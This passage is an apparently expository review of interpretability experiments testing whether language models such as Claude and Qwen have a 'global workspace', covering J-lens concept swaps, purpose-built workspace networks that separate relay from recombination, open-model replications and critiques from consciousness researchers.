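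The last row of the table shows a test of whether the remainder acts through the J-space. Later layers might detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space, from which other components then read it. Holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from a normal run blocks this route. This reduced the success rate for two-hop questions from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect does seem to pass through the J-space.

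Holding the coordinates fixed, however, means they still represent the original concept, so later components receive "spider" from the J-space and "ant" from the remainder. The 6% figure shows that the remainder rarely determines the answer when the two conflict, but not how well the model could use the remainder if the J-space represented neither concept. Removing "spider" from the J-space and blocking "ant" from entering it would come closer to testing that.

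### Several tasks, but which components?

The swap experiments all measure breadth by comparing separate runs, in each of which Claude answers one question. The results for countries are good evidence that Claude can use the same kind of content to answer several kinds of question, as availability in Chalmers's sense requires. They are weaker evidence that the content is broadcast to many components at once, because "China" may have reached only one component in each run.

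The four questions could also share a component, such as an attention head that copies the country to the end of every prompt or an MLP block that retrieves both its capital and its currency. A swap at every position and across many layers changes the input to all these components at once, so it cannot distinguish between the possibilities.

Another experiment in the study gives some evidence that different tasks use the same content at different depths. Claude read sentences that imply something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. Claude normally did both tasks correctly on 63 items.

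Removing the J-lens vector for the implied concept in the later workspace layers made Claude less likely to name the concept, whether it was told to name it or to avoid naming it. Removing the vector in the earlier workspace layers had almost no effect when Claude was told to name the concept, but made Claude about five times as likely to name it when told not to. Suppressing another concept from the same category by an equal amount caused significantly fewer of these errors. The components that help Claude avoid saying a name such as "France" therefore seem to depend on the concept in the earlier layers, while the components that produce the name do not.

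This makes it unlikely that one component accounts for both tasks, but it does not identify the components involved. Researchers could identify them by combining a swap with path patching, so that "China" replaces "France" for only one attention head or MLP block at a time. To look for a broadcast, they would also have to make the swap once and count the components whose outputs change in that run, including those not needed to answer the question.

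## Networks built with a workspace, where every route is known

In a small network built with a workspace, the designers choose the modules and the connections between them, so an experimenter can list every route from a changed message to the answer. When researchers swap "France" for "China" in Claude, nobody has a complete list of the components that might use the content or the places that might hold another copy of it.

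In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) argues that toy models make a theory concrete enough to check. She thinks global workspace theory particularly needs them because it lacks a formal method for deciding whether an arbitrary system contains a workspace, and even a precise definition of broadcasting.

### Earlier trained workspaces

Researchers had trained networks with workspaces for several years, mostly to improve performance. *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) describes networks whose modules share a few memory slots. The modules compete to write to the slots, then all read the result. In a bouncing-ball task, the network's score for telling the balls apart (1 is perfect) was 0.28 without a workspace, 0.92 with five slots and 0.35 with ten. In a visual reasoning task,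 clearing the slots at every layer slowed learning.

Rufin VanRullen's group in Toulouse has built workspaces that connect different kinds of input. *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, 2023) describes one that learned to translate between images and text from four to seven times fewer matched examples than a fully supervised network needed. In *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024), an agent that had learned a task from one kind of input could perform it from another without further training. *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture* (Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues, 2026) adds a selector that helps a workspace cope with corrupted inputs.

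These studies judged their workspaces by accuracy, transfer to new conditions and ablation. Such tests can show that a workspace helps, but not what its messages contain or what the receiving modules do with them. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, came closer to showing this. To compute 9 + 0, their network puts 0 in the workspace and sends it nine times through a module that adds 1, and the researchers could watch the digit rise. But the adding module has no other input, so the design guarantees that it uses the workspace.

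*Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (Phua, 2025) has the same difficulty. It describes small agents that have to remember two cues and report them later. The cues can reach the part that chooses actions only through the workspace. Measures of access were similar with two and four workspace slots and collapsed with none, but an agent can hardly report a cue that never reaches the part that chooses its actions. One of the measures, the "Global Broadcast Index", is based on how similar the slots are to one another, so it would have the same value even if no module read them.

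### A network with divided knowledge

He and Wu built AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters, to test what modules do with a broadcast. Each input describes a world of four people, four objects and four locations, in sentences such as "The holder of football is Jeff" and "Jeff is in the room".

The model has four modules. One reads only the records of who holds what, and another reads only the records of where people are. The other two have no records and only compete for the workspace. A *local* question, such as "Where is Jeff?", needs one kind of record. A *composition* question, such as "Where is the football?", needs both, so information has to pass between the modules.

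The model computes each word of its answer in four rounds. In each round:

1. Each reader forms queries from its private state, the question and the current broadcast, and uses them to look up records in its own memory.
2. Each module updates its private state and writes a message of 640 numbers.
3. The messages compete, and the winners form the next broadcast, which every module receives.

If pₑ is the message from module e, the new broadcast is

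b = Σₑ πₑ pₑ,

where the weights πₑ come from a learned competition that also includes an empty message. The broadcast can therefore mix several messages, but in practice one usually dominates. In four less extensively trained copies of the model, the module with the needed fact had an average weight of at least 0.956 in the third round.

For a question about an object's location, the location reader gives the answer. In He and Wu's terms, it is the *receiver*, and the module that supplies the missing fact is the *source*. The output stage takes as input the question, the answer so far, the receiver's final state and the words it retrieved last. It doesn't read the workspace directly, so a broadcast can affect the answer only through the receiver.

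He and Wu fixed which records each module reads and which module answers each type of question. They trained the model using only the correct answers, so it had to learn what to send, when to send it and how to use what arrived.

### Three answers to one question

Suppose Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The model correctly answers "room" when asked where the football is. The source may have sent "Jeff", and the receiver then looked up Jeff's location in its own records, which He and Wu call *recombination*. Under global workspace theory, a broadcast should work this way. Or the message may already have contained "room", and the receiver passed it on, which they call *relay*.

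Both answer correctly and fail when the message is removed, so neither accuracy nor ablation can distinguish them. The obvious next step is to patch in the source's message from a donor run where Bill has the football. Whether this works depends on where Bill is in the donor's world.

| What the receiver does with the donor's message | Answer if the donor's Bill is in the hospital | Answer if the donor's Bill is in the kitchen |
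|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | Room | Room |
| Relays the donor's answer | Hospital | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital | Hospital |

An ordinary patch uses a donor that differs from the recipient only in who has the football (middle column), so relay and recombination predict the same answer. He and Wu also moved Bill to the kitchen in the donor's world, which makes each possibility predict a different answer. They call "hospital" the *hybrid answer* because it combines the donor's fact about the football with the recipient's fact about Bill.

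To check that the test works, they built two kinds of small reference network. In the relay networks, the receiver's output stage receives only the source's message, so it can only pass that message on. In the recombining networks, the source sends information about the person and the receiver looks up the location. They trained two networks of each kind and ran 1,024 patches on each. In every case, the relay networks gave the donor's answer and the recombining networks gave the hybrid answer.

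### Whether the model needs the broadcast

He and Wu trained four main copies of AFGW and tested each on 512 composition questions about new worlds. The copies answered 2,006 of the 2,048 questions correctly. Setting every broadcast to zero lowered accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points but lowered accuracy on local questions by at most 2.3 points, so the copies could still read their records.

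Because the workspace is the only connection between the modules, He and Wu could calculate the best accuracy any model could reach without it. With the workspace off, the receiver has only the question and its own records to work from. The best possible guesser with that information would be right 46–53% of the time, but the models scored 21–27%, so they had come to depend on the workspace more than the design required.

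The damage that zeroing itself can cause doesn't seem to explain the shortfall. In the less extensively trained copies, replacing the broadcast with an average one or one from another input caused a similar loss.

### What the receiver does with a new message

In the main patching experiment, He and Wu replaced the message that the source writes at the end of the third round, which the receiver uses when it last reads its records. With the patch, the four models gave the hybrid answer in 1,990 of 2,048 cases (97.2%), the donor's answer in 1.0%, and the original answer in 0.7%. Without the patch, they gave the hybrid answer by mistake in 0.4% of cases. As expected, replacing the fourth message, which no module reads, changed nothing.

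Each message includes the words its sender has just retrieved, so the source can easily send a name. Patching only this part of the message produced 1,741 hybrid answers, while patching the rest produced 41.

The 97.2% figure shows that the receiver uses the new name with its own records. It is weaker evidence against relay than it first appears, because the design already made relay difficult. The source in these models cannot read the location records, so it could relay an answer only if the receiver had first sent it the relevant locations.

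He and Wu therefore trained four models in which the source could read both kinds of record. These models could have learned to relay, but the patch still produced the hybrid answer in 1,991 of 2,048 cases. The researchers also changed the records during runs. The answer followed changes to the receiver's records in 4,578 of 4,650 trials, but followed changes to the source's copy of the same facts in only 33.

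Competition for the workspace was not necessary for this use. In models that gave all messages and the empty option equal weight, replacing the source's first three messages produced the hybrid answer in 2,001 of 2,048 cases, and replacing only the third did so in 1,835. Replacing one message had even less effect in two networks with a slot-based workspace like that of Goyal and colleagues. Replacing the third message gave 235 and 213 hybrid answers out of 512, while replacing all three gave 432 and 416. When a network spreads content over several messages, replacing only one can understate the content's importance.

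### How the message changes the answer

A new message could affect the answer either by changing the receiver's queries, so that the receiver looks up Bill instead of Jeff, or by entering the receiver's private state.

He and Wu used two more interventions to distinguish these possibilities. In *restoration*, they left the donor's message in place but gave the receiver its normal queries for the last round. The complete original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In *installation*, they kept the normal message but gave the receiver the queries that the donor's message had caused. This reproduced the patched model's complete answer, also in 2,047 of 2,048 cases.

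Both tests are necessary because restoring the old queries would undo the change in the answer even if that change required the new queries and the new message together. In that case, installing the new queries alone would not reproduce the change. It did, so the changed queries were enough by themselves. Random changes to the queries of the same size as the restoration left 93–97% of the patch's effect intact, so restoration did not work simply by disturbing the receiver.

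The queries also specify whom to look up. He and Wu took a message from another donor, in which a third person, Cara, had the football. When they installed only the queries that this message caused, the models answered with Cara's location in the recipient's world in 572 of 586 cases. Without the intervention, the models had given that answer twice.

The output stage might have favoured this mechanism, because it directly receives the words that the receiver retrieved last. The researchers therefore trained four models without that connection. Changing the queries still accounted for almost all the effect, but the receiver now gathered the relevant information over several rounds. Restoring only the last round's queries undid 487 of 547 changed answers, while restoring those of the last three rounds undid 546.

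### One message for three receivers

The experiments so far tested one receiver at a time. To test breadth, He and Wu trained two copies of another version of the network, in which one source serves three receivers. The source's records show who holds each object. One receiver's records show each person's location, another's show their colour, and the third's show their access rights. If the source's message changes from "Jeff" to "Bill", the receivers should therefore answer with Bill's location, colour and access rights instead of Jeff's.

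Replacing one message made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without the patch. This is close to the best one could expect, because the networks answered all three questions correctly in only 85% of normal runs. The networks never copied the donor's three answers as a set.

Each success has a breadth of 3/3 within a single run. This is more direct evidence of a broadcast than the country swaps in Claude, which tested each question in a separate run. When He and Wu changed the queries of one receiver at a time, only that receiver's answer was affected, so the three answers did not all depend on a single shared lookup.

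The range of uses is narrow, however. All three receivers look up a person's name in a table, and He and Wu trained them together on this task. Global workspace theory covers a much wider range of processes, including memory, speech and the control of action.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

In the most revealing comparison, He and Wu trained two networks that differed only in their training data. In each network, the source could read both kinds of record. For one network, they randomly changed the receiver's records of the answer in every composition example but left the question and correct answer unchanged. This made the receiver's records useless for finding the answer, so only the source could work it out. They trained the other network on reliable records and tested both networks on reliable records.

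| Result on the same 512 questions | Trained with unreliable receiver records | Trained with reliable records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after an ordinary patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after a patch that separates relay from recombination | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the same patch | 0 | 512 |

The last two rows show that one network relays and the other recombines, a difference that the first three rows don't reveal. Changing the records during runs on another set of questions confirmed the difference. In the relaying network, the answer followed the source's records in 1,168 of 1,171 trials and the receiver's in none. In the recombining network, it followed the receiver's records in all 1,171 trials.

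Relay did not require completely useless records. Four more networks had unreliable receiver records in only a quarter of their composition examples, and all four relayed most of the time, giving the donor's answer in 428 to 512 of 512 cases.

Both kinds of network make information from the source available to the receiver, but the content differs. A relaying source sends "kitchen", which helps answer where the football is, while a recombining source sends "Bill", which would also help a module that holds information about Bill's colour or access rights. The person's identity is therefore the better candidate for globally available content, but ordinary patching could not show which network was sending it.

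### A workspace whose broadcast no module needs

A network with a workspace can also learn to do its task without relying on the broadcast. He and Wu trained two networks with four modules, four rounds, competition and a broadcast to all modules. Unlike in AFGW, one module could read every record, and the output stage could read the workspace directly. The inputs were short stories with sentences such as "Anna picked up the milk", followed by questions about where people or objects were.

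The workspace had one slot for the question and another for the modules' messages. Competition determined only what went into the message slot. The researchers removed different parts of the workspace while the networks answered 2,048 questions.

| What the researchers set to zero | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,048 |
| The broadcast messages that the modules receive | 2,048 |
| The messages and the question slot, for the modules | 2,017 |
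| The whole workspace, for the output stage only | 1,643 |
| The whole workspace, for the modules and the output stage | 1,534 |

Replacing the messages in all four rounds with those from a donor also left every answer unchanged. The module that read the records could find who had the milk and then where that person was, so it did not need information from the other modules.

Removing the entire workspace still made the network lose 514 correct answers, about a quarter of the total. Most of the loss came from cutting the workspace off from the output stage, so this ablation alone can't show that the modules were using the broadcast. A shared store can matter to performance even when its broadcast doesn't help the other modules.

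### When a second route hides the first

The opposite mistake is possible when the network has an alternative to the workspace. He and Wu added a direct connection between the two readers of AFGW and trained two networks with the workspace switched off in half of the examples, so the networks had to learn to work with the direct connection alone.

After training, the networks used the workspace even though they could usually do without it. They lost only 22 and 6 of 512 answers when the workspace was zeroed, but replacing one message in it changed 76 and 134 answers to the hybrid answer. Random changes of the same size did so in only 3 and 2 cases.

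Ablating the workspace by setting its broadcast to zero was a poor test of how much the networks normally relied on it, because they had encountered zero broadcasts during training. When the researchers substituted broadcasts from other inputs, the loss rose to 96 and 84 answers.

Restoring the receiver's queries undid almost every change caused by the workspace message and almost every change caused by patching the direct connection. Both routes supplied information to the same lookup. The query tests can therefore show where a receiver uses a content, but not how the content got there.

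### A trial on an ordinary language model

He and Wu also tried the content and query tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a language model not designed around a workspace. They first asked the model to name the owner of an object. In a second user message, they listed people's locker codes and asked for the code of the person just named.

The researchers treated the name the model generated as the message. They replaced the residual stream at that name's position in layer 4 with the state from a donor run in which the model generated a different person's name. As in the football example, they chose donors so that ignoring the name, relaying the donor's code and looking up the new name would each give a different answer.

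The number of hybrid answers rose from 12 to 71 out of 128. The donor's own code appeared in only 11 cases, up from 5 in normal runs. This is a much smaller effect than in AFGW, but Qwen was also less reliable at the task, answering 100 of 128 correctly before any intervention.

For the query test, the researchers changed where the final position directed its attention in layers 20–27. They had chosen these layers using separate examples, because attention to the relevant list entry was strongest there. The patch had changed 72 answers. Restoring the normal attention pattern brought back the original answer in 71 of these cases, and installing the changed pattern without the donor's state reproduced the patched answer in 71. Both tests succeeded in 70 cases. With random attention changes of the same size, both succeeded in only 2.

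These results are good evidence that Qwen used the generated name to decide which locker code to retrieve, but weaker evidence about an internal workspace. The name was already in the visible text, and its state in an early layer probably still represented mostly the word itself, so patching it was rather like editing the conversation. The experiment also used only one task, so it cannot show that the name was available to many consumers.

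### What a researcher has to know in advance

Most of He and Wu's tests can be useful even in a large model without a single channel. But the researcher has to know where to intervene, and each test requires a different amount of knowledge.

| Test | What the researcher needs | What changes if there are other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the network need the channel? | A channel that can be switched off | A small loss no longer means that the network makes little use of it |
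| Does the receiver use the content? | The location of the message, and donors that predict different answers for relay and recombination | The test still measures the use of that message |
| How does the content act? | The place where the receiver reads it | The test finds where the content is used, but not which route carried it |
| How many receivers use it? | The same information for every receiver | The same limits apply to each receiver |

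Calculating how well a network could do without its workspace is the only test that requires the workspace to be the only connection. The other tests need a known message and a known reader. The designers supplied both in AFGW, while the task in Qwen made the name an obvious message and the list an obvious place to look for a reader.

The J-lens may provide the message in a model such as Claude, but it does not identify the readers. If a reader is an MLP block, an experimenter could not simply repeat the restoration test on it, because an MLP block has no separate set of records and queries.

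Choosing donors is also harder, because much of a large model's knowledge is in its weights, which are the same in every run. Suppose the recipient prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the capital of China. If the patched model outputs "Beijing", the patch may have relayed the donor's answer, or it may have carried only the country, with the model then looking up its capital. A donor prompt that asked for China's currency would separate these possibilities. The model would output "Paris" if it ignored the patch, "yuan" if the patch relayed the donor's answer, and "Beijing" if the model recombined the donor's country with the recipient's question.

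The arithmetic swaps in Claude already partly follow this design, since a later component had to add the 7 from the prompt to the inserted 63 to produce an answer such as 70. The swaps are therefore good evidence of recombination, although the component that did the addition is unknown.

Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, proposes a way to search for the shared channel itself. He takes a candidate group of nodes and asks how well activity elsewhere in the network can pass into the group, through it and back out. In a linear approximation, let B describe the inputs to the group, A the changes within it at each step, and C its effects on the rest of the network. The effect of an input after n internal steps is then

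C Aⁿ B.

A group may have one node that receives all the inputs and another that sends all the outputs. If there is no path from the first to the second, the group cannot pass anything on, and this product is zero for every n. Kanai's method also measures how many independent signals can get through and how widely they travel between different parts of the network.

The method was tested on artificial networks of 64 nodes that contained a four-node workspace. It distinguished the workspace from groups that mainly sent signals, groups that mainly received them, and a densely connected hub whose nodes all carried nearly the same signal. It also rejected a group of senders and receivers with no path between them.

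The search still depends on choices such as the size of the candidate group, the number of time steps and how the researcher divides the rest of the network into modules. It also measures how signals pass through the network without identifying their content. A channel carrying finished answers could score as highly as one carrying names for other modules to look up, so a researcher who found a candidate this way would still need donors that distinguish relay from recombination.

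## Replications on open models and the dispute over what was measured

Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the swaps on Claude because its weights are private. Several groups have instead rerun parts of the study on models with public weights, since a J-lens can be computed for any such model. Swaps between countries have generally worked on these models too, but the finding that swaps don't affect some tasks has been harder to repeat.

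### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, to review an early draft. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda (2026) describes a replication he did with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They computed the lens from 25 prompts, compared with 1,000 for Claude, though Nanda notes that Anthropic found in its own checks that 10 were almost as good.

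| Test | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model is about to name | Weak effect in the expected direction |
| Telling the model to hold a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Reading and swapping concepts in multilingual prompts | Successful |
| Prompts with typing errors | Successful |
| Reading concepts that a prompt calls to mind | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
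| Swapping the unspoken step in two-hop questions | Weak effect, smaller than that of swapping the answer |
| Planned rhymes and arithmetic | Failed |

The two-hop result is ambiguous. In Claude, swapping the unspoken concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, but in Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy. They included pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions may be so simply related that replacing the country's direction also replaces much of the capital's. The answer could then change without any later component looking up the new capital.

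Nanda is convinced that language models have a "cognitive space" in which they store intermediate results, and he reports that the core claims held up on Qwen. He is most persuaded by the experiments that swapped unspoken steps, rhymes and arithmetic in Claude, but the same tests failed or gave ambiguous results on Qwen. He suggests that experimenter mistakes or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. For now, his replication is better evidence that the lens can read a model's states than that many downstream processes use what it reads.

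*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) later used the same Qwen model as a baseline for tests on other architectures. When Wang and Reid asked what the largest land animal eats, unspoken words such as "mammal" were absent from the readouts below layer 20 of 64 and appeared between layers 24 and 48. They also warn that the result can depend on the method. In one test, removing a single J-lens direction seemed to have no effect, but removing ten did.

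### Swaps in smaller models

*JLence*, a public code repository, documents a reproduction on four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In Gemma-2-9b, for instance, the probability of "Beijing" rose to 0.42 and that of "Asia" to 0.96. By this count, the breadth is 4/4, as in Claude.

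A control experiment makes this result harder to interpret. The same edit should have little effect on a question about Germany, because the state there represents Germany rather than France. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probability of "Beijing" stayed at about 0.005. But in Gemma-2-9b, which normally gives "Berlin" a probability of 0.58, the edit made "Beijing" the top answer at 0.72. The edit seems to have replaced "a European country" rather than "France". This can happen because a swap uses only two vectors to describe the state, so it treats whatever Germany has in common with France as "France". An experimenter who tested only prompts about France would measure the breadth correctly but attribute it to the wrong content.

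The contrast between tasks did not reappear in the smaller models. Anthropic says that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does, such as speaking fluently, and Claude kept writing in Spanish after researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". In the smaller models, the language swap changed the answer when the model had to name the language, but it also made the model continue the text in fluent French. In Gemma-2-9b, agreement with the normal continuation fell from 100% to 24%.

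Ablation was no more selective. Removing 40 J-space directions from Gemma-2-9b lowered its scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered them by almost as much (31.8%). On more automatic tasks, removing random directions lowered scores more (42.9%) than removing J-space directions did (17.4%).

The developer's explanation is that these models use J-space directions for nearly everything and that selective use emerges only in larger ones. The edits may also have differed. In Claude, the researchers changed only the tokens of the question, not the passage, so a stronger edit or one at more positions could have reached information that the continuation relies on. In either case, the smaller models provide evidence of more breadth because the content also affects the choice of the next word, but they lack the division between flexible and automatic processing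 that global workspace theory predicts.

Two sizes of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, answered only 22 of 180 two-hop questions correctly. The lens could read the unspoken concept in 13 of these cases, but swapping it changed none of the 22 answers. The same test changed 18 of 37 answers in a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and no instruction training. The samples are small, but the GPT-2 results show that the lens can read a concept even when swapping it has no effect.

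### Contents that the lens misses

A swap can also fail when the model does use the content. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a tool for viewing and editing a model's residual stream, and compares J-lens swaps with patching in the whole activation for the new word. On two tasks that involve looking up facts, the swap produced the new word's answer for 73% and 45% of pairs. On antonyms and translation, the swap worked at most 7% of the time, while patching the whole activation worked 80–88% of the time.

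The activation therefore contained the information needed for the task, but the J-lens direction did not capture it. Across 100 pairs, the swap resembled the successful patch less when the lens ranked a word lower at that word's own token (a rank correlation of −0.62). Before concluding from a failed swap that a task does not use some content, an experimenter should check that the lens detects that content and that patching the whole activation also fails.

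The lens may also miss how concepts relate to one another. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts but assign them different roles. In *A Bag of Concepts*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether the J-space holds these roles in Qwen3.6-27B and two versions of Gemma 3. They trained probes to classify whether a given person was performing the action or receiving it, with chance accuracy at 50%.

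| Source of the information, at the end of the sentence | Qwen3.6-27B (%) | Gemma-3-12B (%) | Gemma-3-27B-IT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 |
| Everything outside the J-space component | 98.4 | 94.9 | 97.4 |
| Random subspace of the same size | 64.3 | 58.9 | 59.0 |
| J-space component | 58.7 | 57.3 | 57.4 |

The probes that scored highly had probably learned something specific to each pair of nouns, rather than a general code for who did what. When the researchers trained a probe on some pairs and tested it on a new one, its accuracy on the whole residual stream was only 28%, worse than guessing.

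Dawlah and colleagues also removed ten J-lens directions at the person's name. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, accuracy on questions about roles fell from 99% to 74%, but the model could still recall facts about the people. A matched random ablation did almost no such damage. This suggests that the model uses something in the J-space to keep track of roles, even though the probe could not find the roles there. The other two models showed no such specific damage.

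They also checked their editing method by swapping identities, such as "doctor" for "nurse". In all three models, this barely changed the probability of the other person's name. But they edited only one layer, whereas the researchers who studied Claude edited many. Their failure to change roles by editing the J-space is therefore weak evidence that the J-space does not affect roles.

### Whether the J-lens can find only reportability

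The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research* (2026) that the study is circular because the J-lens selects directions by their influence on the model's words. He thinks the researchers have measured a disposition to report and relabelled it a global workspace. He also asks how reportability could not involve internal reasoning and generalisation.

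He is right about some of the results, such as the swaps that change which sport Claude names. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the method is also biased towards directions whose effects grow across layers and stay consistent across contexts and distances in the text. Such directions are likely to look influential and broadly connected whatever the model uses them for.

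The effects on unspoken reasoning, such as the change from "8" to "6" when "ant" replaces "spider", are harder to explain as circular. The method does not guarantee them, since such swaps failed in GPT-2. The Spanish passages also count against circularity. If the method found an effect wherever a model could report the content, Claude should have started writing in French, but it did not.

*Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) tests G0.5, a robot model that receives an instruction, writes a plan and then moves an arm. Changing the instruction redirects both the plan and the arm. Editing what the lens reads changed the side named in the plan, left or right, in 88% of cases, but the researchers concluded that language and action do not share a workspace in this model. So a content can be reportable without controlling action. This is a more direct answer to Hoel's charge that the two must go together,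 but it also shows that researchers cannot assume J-space contents are globally available in every model.

Nanda suggests why a lens built from words might find contents with other uses. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" that it may or may not need later. Many later circuits may use "basketball", so it is efficient to write it along one consistent direction that they can all read. One possible use is saying the word, which would link the same direction to the output. There would be less reason to use a shared direction for a fact that only one circuit ever needed.

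Hoel's second argument is that the logit lens, an even more direct measure of what the model is about to say, captures much of the same structure. The Anthropic researchers acknowledge this, and in the *JLence* tests the logit lens did as well as the J-lens in the middle layers of the smallest model. This undermines the idea that only the J-lens can find these contents, but has little bearing on whether the model uses them.

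Part of the circularity objection still holds, because a search for verbalisable contents cannot show whether a network also has widely usable contents that it cannot easily verbalise. The antonym and translation results suggest that the lens misses some useful contents. The study therefore supports the claim that some verbalisable contents are widely available better than the claim that the widely available contents are the verbalisable ones.

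Hoel argues more broadly that a theory becomes unfalsifiable if it equates consciousness with what a system can report. This objection applies to inferring consciousness from availability. Experimenters can test whether a content is available without resolving the objection, because they predict each consumer's answer before making the swap, and any of these predictions can fail.

### The search for three blocks of layers

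The Anthropic researchers divide Claude's layers into an early "sensory" range, a middle "workspace" range and a late "motor" range that prepares the next word. Part of their evidence comes from a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each layer, they centre the J-lens vectors of many words and make a table K of the dot products between every pair. The similarity of layers A and B is the cosine between their tables:

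CKA(A, B) = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖).

A value of 1 means that the words have the same relations to one another in both layers, even if each word's direction differs between the layers. A chart of all pairs of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows three fairly sharp blocks.

Hoel considers these blocks important because the method computes the vectors separately for each layer and does not force neighbouring layers to match. He cites someone else's charts for open models, which lack three sharp blocks, but says he does not want to rely on them too heavily. Nanda saw four or five overlapping bands in Qwen 3.6 27B. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, found an input block, a long middle block and a small output block in Qwen3-1.7B, but says that an AI agent ran the experiments almost autonomously and that he is not an expert. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a broad split between early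 and late layers in Qwen3-VL-8B, which also processes images.

A modest version of Hoel's point about the layers therefore holds, namely that a sharp three-part structure is not a general feature of language models. The Anthropic researchers report more gradual transitions in some Claude models and say that skipping layers made the transitions look sharper than they were. They also call their boundary between workspace and motor layers "somewhat post-hoc".

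This matters less for availability than for the comparison with the brain. Components at layer 30 learn to read the directions used at layer 30, so a content could be available to all of them even if the geometry changed gradually throughout the network. Two layers could also have identical geometry without any component reading either. Searching for blocks of layers with similar geometry therefore cannot replace counting the components that read a content.

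### A set, a stream or a workspace

Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who work on the possible consciousness and moral status of AI at Eleos AI and Rethink Priorities, distinguish three claims that the phrase "global workspace" might express:

- Privileged set: some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- Privileged stream: these representations form a unified whole, for example because they share mechanisms and influence what enters next.
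- Workspace: the stream also has the structure that global workspace theory describes, including specialised modules and broadcast to all of them.

They consider the evidence for a privileged set strong. A set could exist without a stream if, for instance, the model used one group of contents for arithmetic and another for creative writing, each through its own circuits. The J-lens would find both groups because both affect the model's words, and researchers might mistake this shared effect for a shared mechanism.

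Claude shows some signs of a stream. Only a limited number of J-lens vectors are active at once, earlier results shape later ones in multi-step arithmetic, and some attention heads preferentially carry J-space contents. The commentators find the evidence about heads inconclusive because the scores are averages, so each head might carry only part of the J-space. They would find heads that carried a wider range of its contents more faithfully to be stronger evidence.

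They also ask how closely the J-space matches the real workspace, if there is one, which they call the W-space. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien", although one concept might cover all three. The W-space might also distinguish a dog that acts from a dog that something happens to. Dawlah and colleagues could not decode this kind of role information from the J-space.

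This mismatch limits the accuracy of any count of how much the workspace can hold. Several active vectors may express one concept, which makes the count too high, while contents without a suitable word make it too low. Some researchers are working on better directions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the lens to longer expressions in five open models, and *iLens* (2026) reports stronger effects than existing editing methods on tests that include verbal report and use across tasks. If swaps using better directions affect more tasks, the J-lens experiments have underestimated breadth.

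The commentators see two gaps in the full workspace claim. First, traditional theory assumes modules that do sophisticated work independently, but a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits of varying complexity. Second, without clear modules, it is unclear what broadcasting to all of them would mean. The commentators do not object to Anthropic's use of "global workspace", but they distinguish broad influence on later computations from broadcast in the traditional sense.

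### Tests adapted from research on people

Dehaene and Naccache accept that Claude meets C1, their criterion of global availability. They are impressed that Anthropic's team searched for reportable contents and found that the model also used them for flexible reasoning. They regard the absence of dedicated workspace neurons as an implementation detail, since the criterion concerns what the contents do.

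They still want to see more of the tests that researchers use to study conscious access in people. One of these looks for competition between tasks. People busy with one demanding task are slower to notice or respond to another, which suggests that both need the same limited channel. When Claude had to hold a concept in mind while doing arithmetic, its performance fell moderately. The researchers also found that the roughly 25 concepts active in the J-space tend to belong to only a few coherent ideas, perhaps six across all layers.

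Another test varies the delay between a cue and what it predicts. People and animals can learn without awareness that a tone predicts a puff of air if the two overlap, but according to workspace theory they need conscious access if a second or two separates them. In a version for Claude, the first word of a list determines the last. For example, every list that begins with "violin" ends with "river", with a varying number of words in between. In preliminary results, ablating the J-space impaired completion when the gap was long but not when the two words were adjacent. The comparison with people is imperfect because attention heads can attend directly to the first word, so the model does not have to keep it active throughout the delay.

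The *local-global test* uses sequences such as AAAAB. After the sequence has been repeated several times, the final B breaks the local pattern of repeated As but fits the global pattern. Brains can detect the local change during sleep or coma, but using the global pattern seems to require consciousness. Researchers could usefully test whether a J-space edit changes a language model's use of the global pattern but not its sensitivity to the local one.

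Dehaene and Naccache also propose testing for ignition by showing a model an image at gradually increasing contrast, and for deliberate control by asking it to avoid an obvious answer. The researchers have since run versions of these tests on Claude, using blended country names and the prompt that implies France. The avoidance test is the most relevant to availability, because the model has to use "France" for something other than saying it.

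### What "global" should require

Some of these disagreements could end with better data, while others depend on how people define the word "global".

| Question | What would settle it |
|---|---|
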